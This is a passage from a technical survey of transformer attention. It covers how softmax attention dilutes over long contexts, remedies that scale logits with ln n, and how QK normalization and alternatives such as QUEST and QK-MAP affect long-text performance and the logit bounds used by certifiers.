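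Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, replied that a small attention weight doesn't always prevent a correct answer. They built a transformer that decides whether a bit string starts with a 1. Every symbol after the first has a value of zero in the attention layer and adds nothing to the output, so even a tiny weight on the first symbol gives the output the right sign. The model was always correct on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but became less confident as the strings got longer.

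Layer normalization can restore the confidence by magnifying the signal that attention has diluted, but only if its constant ε is zero. A positive ε makes the layer Lipschitz, meaning its sensitivity is finite, so Hahn's limit applies again and the layer cannot fully recover the signal.

Trained models did much worse than the hand-built one. Transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on strings of about 10 symbols did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000. Chiang and Cholak explain this with a simple head that gives the first of n symbols a logit of c and the others a logit of zero. Unless the other symbols' values are exactly zero, the answer is reliable only when the first symbol gets more than half of the attention, which requires c > ln(n − 1). Nothing in training on short strings pushes c higher than those strings require.

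Veličković and colleagues proved that this dilution must eventually happen in any ordinary transformer whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary. Standard attention logits are unbounded only if token vectors can be arbitrarily large. A finite vocabulary has only finitely many input vectors, so the vectors at every layer stay within a fixed region, however long the text is. The logits are therefore bounded too, although the bound can be far too large to matter in practice.

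They also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Accuracy falls partly because attention becomes less sharp and partly because the wrong item sometimes gets the highest logit on large sets. Forcing all the attention onto the top logit after training can therefore make the results worse.

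### Letting the temperature depend on length

Since the required spread grows with ln n, one remedy is to multiply the logits by ln n, as Chiang and Cholak do. In their example with c = 1, the first symbol then gets n/(2n − 1) of the attention, which is just over half at every length. With this change, models trained on short strings were perfect on strings of 1,000 symbols. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, it raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 11.4 to 12.4 when models were trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths.

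Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, tested whether a model would learn this form in training. A language model with 162 million parameters learned a separate logit multiplier for each context length n up to 1,024, and the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Nakanishi then set the multiplier to s·ln n, with s learned for each head. As n grows, the top key's weight approaches 1 if its original logit exceeds the next one by more than 1/s, and approaches 0 if the gap between the highest and lowest original logits is less than 1/s.

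In training on about 419 billion tokens, this scaling lowered the loss by only 0.008 at the training length of 1,024. The benefit was on longer texts, where the model could still find a planted piece of information at about ten times the training length. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that the same scaling helped on long texts with two different position encodings. According to *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, Chen and colleagues proved that scaling with ln n is necessary to keep attention sharp.

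With this remedy, the logit bound grows with context length. Suppose a head with QK normalization and unit gains uses a multiplier that equals 1 at 8,192 keys. At 131,072 keys, the multiplier is 1.31, which raises the logit bound from 11.3 to 14.8. If the distractors are orthogonal to the query, the top key can get 95% of the attention, compared with 38% without the multiplier. A certifier can still use a finite bound, but only for a stated maximum context length.

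In the original form of QK normalization, Henry and colleagues used a starting scale that grows with the length of the training texts. It would be 34 for texts of 131,072 tokens. But the scale doesn't adjust when a later text is longer.

Some other methods set the temperature based on the input's content. Veličković and colleagues lower it when the attention weights are too evenly spread. This fix, which they call ad hoc, raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%. A multiplier of ln n is easier for a certifier to handle than these temperatures because it stays constant when the token vectors change.

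The need for a large spread is specific to the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies α-entmax, a replacement that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. With α = 1.5, a key whose logit leads all the others by 2 gets all the attention, however many keys there are, so a logit bound of 1 would be enough. The softmax certificates described earlier don't carry over directly, though Ataei notes that others have computed exact worst cases for sparsemax, the version with α = 2.

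### Spread within an input and movement between inputs

Sharp focus needs a large spread R between the logits of different keys on the same input. A head can have a large R and still have the small logit width Δ that a tight local certificate needs, meaning that each logit stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly. Ataei also computes a measure of how evenly a head spreads its attention, but none of the error bounds use it.

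The same head with QK normalization, unit gains and orthogonal distractors can put 98.8% of its attention on one of 1,000 keys, using a logit spread of 11.3. If the query and each key can move by 0.1% of their length, the earlier estimate gives a logit width of at most 0.045, about 1/250 of the spread.

Spread and logit width aren't completely independent, because multiplying the logits by a constant increases both. To keep 90% focus when the number of keys grows from 1,000 to 131,072, a head has to raise its spread from 9.1 to 14.0. If it does this by scaling all its logits, the logit width grows by the same factor of 1.54. For small perturbations, the radius that keeps Δ below a given value then shrinks by only about a third, although the context is 131 times as long.

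The conflict is much harder to avoid when one limit on Δ has to hold for all inputs, because a head that selects different tokens for different inputs has to change its logits. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to one token on one input and to another token on a different input. Each input has 1,000 keys, and all logits except the selected token's are equal. The first token's logit then has to be at least 9.1 higher than the second's on one input and at least 9.1 lower on the other. Their difference changes by at least 18.2, so at least one of the two logits changes by 9.1 or more.

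## Models trained with and without QK normalization

QK normalization can make a model less capable even when its logit bound leaves room for sharp attention, because it also discards the lengths of the queries and keys. Several groups have measured its effect on ability by training similar models with and without it, but they computed no safety certificates. QK normalization mostly helps or makes little difference on short texts, but it usually hurts performance on long ones.

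### What query and key lengths encode

A dot product depends on two lengths and an angle:

q · k = ‖q‖ · ‖k‖ · cos θ

Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, distinguish the effects of query length and key length. The query's length multiplies every logit that one token computes, so it acts as a separate inverse temperature for that token. The key's length multiplies the logits that a token receives from all queries, so a token with a long key attracts extra attention from every query pointing in roughly the same direction as its key.

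Suppose a query of length 2 has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with two keys of lengths 4 and 8. Without the usual scaling, the logits are 4 and 8, so the longer key gets about 55 times the weight of the shorter. If the model normalizes the keys, both get equal weight. The learned gains can't restore the difference, because all tokens share them.

Queries and keys differ in length even when a model normalizes the input to attention, because the query and key matrices stretch some directions more than others. Training can make some kinds of token more prominent through these differences in length.

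Tao and colleagues tested whether trained models rely on these lengths. In models with 190 million parameters, they exchanged the lengths of keys at the same position in different texts and left the directions unchanged. This raised the loss by 0.188 with standard attention, which is good evidence that standard attention uses key lengths. With QK normalization, the loss rose by only 0.00012. This mainly confirms that the normalization works, since exchanging lengths that are already almost equal changes almost nothing. Exchanging query lengths in the standard model raised the loss by only 0.017.

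These figures are for the joined keys of all 12 heads, which the QK-normalized model scales together. When Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths within each head separately, the loss rose by 0.628 with QK normalization and 0.769 without it. Layerwise normalization therefore leaves most of the information in these lengths available, because the model can still divide the total length differently among the heads for each token. Headwise normalization would remove most of that information.

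An artificial task from Govindarajan and colleagues shows how QK normalization can fail when vector length matters a lot. Each example is a list of vectors, and the model has to find the one drawn from a different random distribution and output the answer attached to it. In about half of the examples, the right vector also lies close to a fixed point, which gives the model a shortcut. Models with QK normalization almost never learned the general rule, whatever the training settings. Govindarajan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the right vector differs from the others partly in its length. Their own method, which normalizes only the keys, succeeded in 58% of runs. Ordinary text probably depends on length much less than this task.

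### The cost on long texts

Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025), in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, first reported that QK normalization can hurt performance on long texts. They trained models with 8 billion parameters at the AI company Cohere on 750 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on texts of up to 65,536 tokens. The models with and without QK normalization were almost equal on ordinary measures, with validation losses of 1.53 and 1.52 and scores of 48.2% and 48.6% on the knowledge test MMLU. But on a test of finding one planted sentence (the "needle") in a text of 65,536 tokens, the model with QK normalization scored 7.93 out of 10 and the model without it scored 9.82. Yang and colleagues then left QK normalization out of their new design.

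They trained only one model of each kind. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the OLMo models, trained a collection of 26 models called OlmPool, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 140 billion tokens of the same data, then on 10 billion tokens from longer texts to extend its context to 64,000 tokens. The designs differ only in choices that the developers of Llama, Qwen or OLMo had already made, but scores on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks such as retrieval and question answering, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens.

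OLMo 3 combines QK normalization with post-sublayer norm, which normalizes each block's output instead of its input. Replacing both with pre-norm, which normalizes the input, raised the OLMo-like model's score by 6 points. Adding both to the Llama 3 design lowered its score by almost 4 points. These comparisons change two things at once. Bertsch and colleagues couldn't test post-sublayer norm without QK normalization because training diverged, but they did test QK normalization with pre-norm.

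| Design | HELMET, 32K | HELMET, 64K | RULER, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-like, pre-norm | 53.7 | 47.8 | 57.3 |
| OLMo-like, pre-norm, layerwise QK normalization | 46.3 | 39.1 | 49.5 |
| OLMo-like, post-sublayer norm, layerwise QK normalization | 47.5 | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| OLMo-like, post-sublayer norm, headwise QK normalization | 46.9 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| Llama-like, pre-norm | 52.4 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Llama-like, pre-norm, layerwise QK normalization | 51.4 | 42.4 | 50.7 |
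| Llama-like, post-sublayer norm, layerwise QK normalization | 48.5 | 39.6 | 44.2 |

(RULER is a set of artificial retrieval tasks.)

In the OLMo-like design, QK normalization accounts for the whole drop in score at 32,000 tokens. Adding it with pre-norm lowers the score by 7.4 points, and then switching from pre-norm to output normalization raises it by 1.2. In the Llama-like design, QK normalization lowers the score by only 1.0 point, and the switch to output normalization lowers it by another 2.9. Bertsch and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the difference to QK normalization, which is true at this length for the OLMo-like design but not for the Llama-like one.

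Some of these differences could be due to chance. OlmPool contains four pairs of models that differ only in their random starting weights, and their HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens differ by 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5 points. A single difference of 1.0 or 2.9 points is therefore weak evidence. The results are clearer at 64,000 tokens, where QK normalization with pre-norm lowers the score by 8.7 points in the OLMo-like design and 6.0 in the Llama-like one, while the largest difference within a pair is 4.8.

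A certifier would prefer headwise normalization, because with 32 heads its logit bound is 32 times tighter than the layerwise one. Bertsch and colleagues describe headwise normalization as slightly worse for long texts. In the OLMo-like design, this holds for HELMET at 32,000 tokens, but the headwise model did better on both tests at 64,000. In a design with sliding windows and shared keys, the headwise model scored 29.9 at 32,000 tokens, the lowest in OlmPool. The closest layerwise model scored 42.7, although the two started from different random weights. So the evidence doesn't show that the tighter bound consistently worsens results on long texts.

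The arithmetic limit on focus can't explain why the layerwise models did worse, because even with unit gains, a layerwise bound in the hundreds lets a head put nearly all its attention on one of 64,000 tokens. The loss of length information is a more plausible cause, but the way normalization changes training could also be responsible.

### How the cost grows and why ordinary tests miss it

Bertsch and colleagues studied three other choices that save computation. The first is grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head. The second is sliding windows, where each token attends only to the nearest 4,096 tokens in three out of four layers. The third is training on texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 before the context extension.

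These choices are much more harmful in combination. Sliding windows lower the score by 1.1 points in a model without shared keys, but by about 9 points on average in models with them. The harm from normalization also seems to grow. Adding QK normalization and post-sublayer norm to the Llama-like design lowers the score by almost 4 points. If the design also has sliding windows, the same two changes lower the average over two sets of starting weights by about 7 points, from 44.2 to 37.0, though the normalized models are also slightly smaller. The number of these four choices present in a model explains 67% of the variation in HELMET scores across OlmPool.

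A developer could easily miss this during training. The loss at the end of pretraining explains only 29% of the variation in long-text scores, and the average result on 16 short benchmarks explains 17%. Even HELMET's own tasks at 8,000 tokens, run before the context extension, explain only 32%. Bertsch and colleagues therefore recommend extending the context of an early version of the model and testing it on long texts, which gave useful results after 140 billion tokens.

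More training on long texts didn't remove the differences. After 50 billion tokens of context extension, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama-like design did after 1 billion. Bertsch and colleagues also followed the OLMo-like and worst designs through 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the gap remained. But both designs use QK normalization, so we can't tell from that comparison whether QK normalization lowers scores less in a fully trained model.

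### Does normalization flatten attention?

Yang and colleagues argue that removing the lengths brings the logits closer together, which spreads attention more evenly and lets irrelevant text interfere. As evidence, they measured entropy, which is higher when attention is more even. For texts of 8,000 tokens, it was 10.7 with QK normalization and 6.0 without. If these numbers are in bits, as their size implies, they correspond to even attention over about 1,700 tokens with QK normalization and 65 without.

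Bertsch and colleagues found the opposite. In OlmPool, heads with QK normalization had lower entropy, and models with higher entropy tended to do better on long texts.

Both results can be right, because the two groups measured different distributions. Yang and colleagues combined the attention of many heads before calculating the entropy, while Bertsch and colleagues calculated it for each head separately. Suppose one head puts all its attention on one token and a second head puts all its attention on another. Each head has an entropy of zero, but the average of their attention distributions has an entropy of 1 bit. QK normalization could therefore make individual heads sharper while also making different heads attend to more varied tokens.

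Attention sinks may also contribute. In Yang and colleagues' standard model, 39% of the attention went to the first ten tokens of an 8,000-token text. A sink that many heads share lowers the entropy of their combined attention, if the calculation includes the sink tokens. But a single head with a strong sink can have high entropy. A head that gives 40% of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 32,000 others has an entropy of about 10 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for a head without a sink that attends evenly to 100 tokens. This is consistent with OlmPool, where models without QK normalization had both stronger sinks and higher entropy.

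The two groups also used different texts. Yang and colleagues measured attention on prompts with a planted sentence, while Bertsch and colleagues measured it on ordinary long documents such as books and government reports.

High attention entropy doesn't necessarily hurt retrieval. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) studied models that use both attention with rotary position embeddings and attention without position encoding. The attention without position encoding had higher entropy and also retrieved the relevant text more often.

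The studies agree more closely on how much attention a planted sentence receives, which is a more direct measure. Yang and colleagues found that it receives less with QK normalization, and Bertsch and colleagues found the same for both the headwise and layerwise forms. In Tao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, the ratio of attention on relevant text to attention on distracting text was 0.238 with QK normalization and 0.272 without. With three planted pieces of evidence, the difference almost disappeared (0.415 and 0.418).

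This lower attention may not be what causes the worse scores. In OlmPool, attention to the planted sentence correlated at most slightly with performance, and the models hardly differed in how their heads retrieved the sentence while writing the answer. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that their models may be too weak for such heads to be measured reliably.

### Where normalization helps

Henry and colleagues introduced QK normalization to improve quality. In their experiments on low-resource translation, it raised scores by 0.9 BLEU on average over five language pairs. The texts were short, so these experiments couldn't detect a loss of quality at 32,000 tokens.

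QK normalization has also helped small language models. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) reports that adding it to a GPT model with 500 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens in sequences of about 1,000, lowered the final validation loss by 2.6%. Tao and colleagues found an advantage at 190 and 370 million parameters that disappeared in larger models. The table shows their validation losses, including those for QK-MAP, an alternative they propose.

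| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard attention | QK normalization | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 2 billion | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370 million | 4 billion | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760 million | 8 billion | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

The training texts were only 2,048 tokens long, so the near-tie in the larger models is consistent with both the small differences that Yang and colleagues found on ordinary tests and the weaker performance on long texts.

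Training stability can matter more than these differences. In OlmPool, models trained with QK normalization had fewer sudden jumps in gradient size. Govindarajan and colleagues found that two larger vision transformers with standard attention crashed during training under one recipe, while versions with QK normalization reached 79.0% and 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, also got good retrieval on fairly long texts from a model with QK normalization. They trained models with 760 million parameters on texts of 16,384 tokens from the start. One version of their ordinary transformer had headwise QK normalization, output gates and several other changes. In an easy test, where the planted sentence contains both the question and the answer, this version found the sentence every time within the training length. It also partly succeeded on longer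 texts, which Lin and colleagues don't report for the version without these changes. Because the changes were made together, we can't tell from the comparison whether normalization caused the improvement. The weaker retrieval in the other studies might depend partly on training with short texts first and extending the context later.

The forgetting transformer complicates certification because its full logits have no lower limit that holds for all text lengths. The model computes a forget gate f between 0 and 1 for each token. Before the softmax, it adds to each logit the sum of ln f over all tokens after the key, up to and including the query's own. If every gate is 0.9, this lowers the logit of a key 1,000 tokens back by 105. QK normalization bounds the dot product but not this added sum.

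### Normalizing only the keys

Govindarajan and colleagues object that QK normalization forces the same sharpness on all tokens. Their method, QUEST, divides each key by its length but leaves the query as it is:

s = q · (k / ‖k‖)

No token can then attract extra attention through a long key, but each token can still control how sharply it attends to others.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the absolute logit is at most ‖q‖, so QUEST by itself gives no bound over all inputs. A normalization layer in front of attention does give one:

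B = √d_model · max|γ_x| · ‖W_Q‖

With 4,096 entries per token, unit gains and a spectral norm of 1, B is 64. This is tighter than the 362 for an ordinary head with the same dimensions, and it doesn't depend on the key matrix. Training can still raise B through the query matrix, though Govindarajan and colleagues found that query lengths stayed stable.

On ImageNet, a very small vision transformer averaged 73.4% accuracy over three training runs with QUEST, 72.6% with standard attention and between 71.6% and 72.5% with three forms of QK normalization. The two larger models that crashed with standard attention reached 79.7% and 74.9% with QUEST, again better than with QK normalization.

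The results for language are less consistent. In a model with 90 million parameters, Govindarajan and colleagues measured a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 28.9 with standard attention, 28.6 with QK normalization and 28.5 with QUEST. Tao and colleagues compared the same methods at 190 million parameters and got 122.8, 111.8 and 116.1, so QK normalization did better than QUEST in their comparison. They trained their models only briefly, which explains the high perplexities.

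Tao and colleagues also replaced 5% of the words with "AAA". Perplexity rose by 56% with standard attention and by 59% with either QUEST or QK normalization, so neither method protected against this change. In Govindarajan and colleagues' image tests, models with QUEST were slightly more robust. Under a standard attack, the small vision transformer classified 45.3% of images correctly with QUEST and 43.7% without it.

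### Encoding length in a bounded way

Tao and colleagues designed QK-MAP to limit logits without discarding length. It first passes the token vector x through waves with learned frequencies:

Φ(x) = ( cos(W_p x + b), sin(W_p x + b) )

The model then multiplies Φ(x) by separate matrices to get the queries and keys. The values still come from x itself.

The squares of each cosine and its matching sine add up to 1, so with m frequencies the feature vector Φ(x) always has length √m. If x moves by a small vector δ, each cosine-sine pair moves around its circle by the matching entry of W_p δ, so the features move a total distance of ‖W_p δ‖. The Lipschitz constant of the map is therefore exactly ‖W_p‖, the spectral norm of its projection. Unlike RMS normalization, the periodic map has no steep region near zero, but its design doesn't limit how large ‖W_p‖ can become during training.

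The logits also have a bound for every input:

B = m · ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_K‖ / √d_h

Tao and colleagues set m to half the number of entries in a token vector. With 4,096 entries, a head width of 128 and spectral norms of 1, B is 181. If each token can move by one unit, a logit changes by at most 8·‖W_p‖. For an ordinary head with normalized inputs and the same dimensions, the change is at most 11.3.

These results hold for the direct version of QK-MAP, which Tao and colleagues used for the experiment with exchanged key lengths. For the comparison up to 7 billion parameters, they used a version that adds part of the original vector:

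Ψ(x) = Φ(x) + α ⊙ x

The learned vector α starts at zero. The Lipschitz constant is still finite over all inputs, at most ‖W_p‖ + max|α|. But the length of the features now grows with x, so without the normalization layer in front, the logits have no bound over all inputs. With that layer, the features have length at most √m + max|α|·‖x‖. In the same example, the logit bound rises from 181 to 236 if the largest entry of α is 0.1, and to about 1,055 if it is 1. The bound for an ordinary head is 362, so a certifier would have to check the trained α before expecting any benefit.

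QK-MAP had the lowest validation loss at every size, but its advantage over standard attention shrank from 0.21 at 190 million parameters to 0.03 at 7 billion. The largest QK-MAP model also had the best average accuracy on eight short tasks, at 56.8%, compared with 55.9% for standard attention and 55.5% for QK normalization. A run of 20 billion tokens is very short for a model of this size, and Tao and colleagues didn't extend the context, so these results don't show whether QK-MAP avoids the cost on long texts.

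The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. Tao and colleagues argue that QK-MAP preserves the magnitude of the input, but their models normalize x just before the periodic map, so its length hardly varies between tokens. The keys can still have different lengths after the final matrix, and exchanging them raised the loss by 0.194, about as much as in standard attention. QK-MAP may do better than QK normalization because it lets these lengths vary. That wouldn't explain why it also does better than standard attention, which lets them vary too. The extra nonlinear step is another possible cause.

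The direct version, which has the stronger guarantees, did better than both alternatives on the eight tasks at 370 and 760 million parameters. At 1 billion, it averaged 51.1%, slightly below standard attention (51.4%) and QK normalization (52.0%). Tao and colleagues report no result for it at 7 billion.
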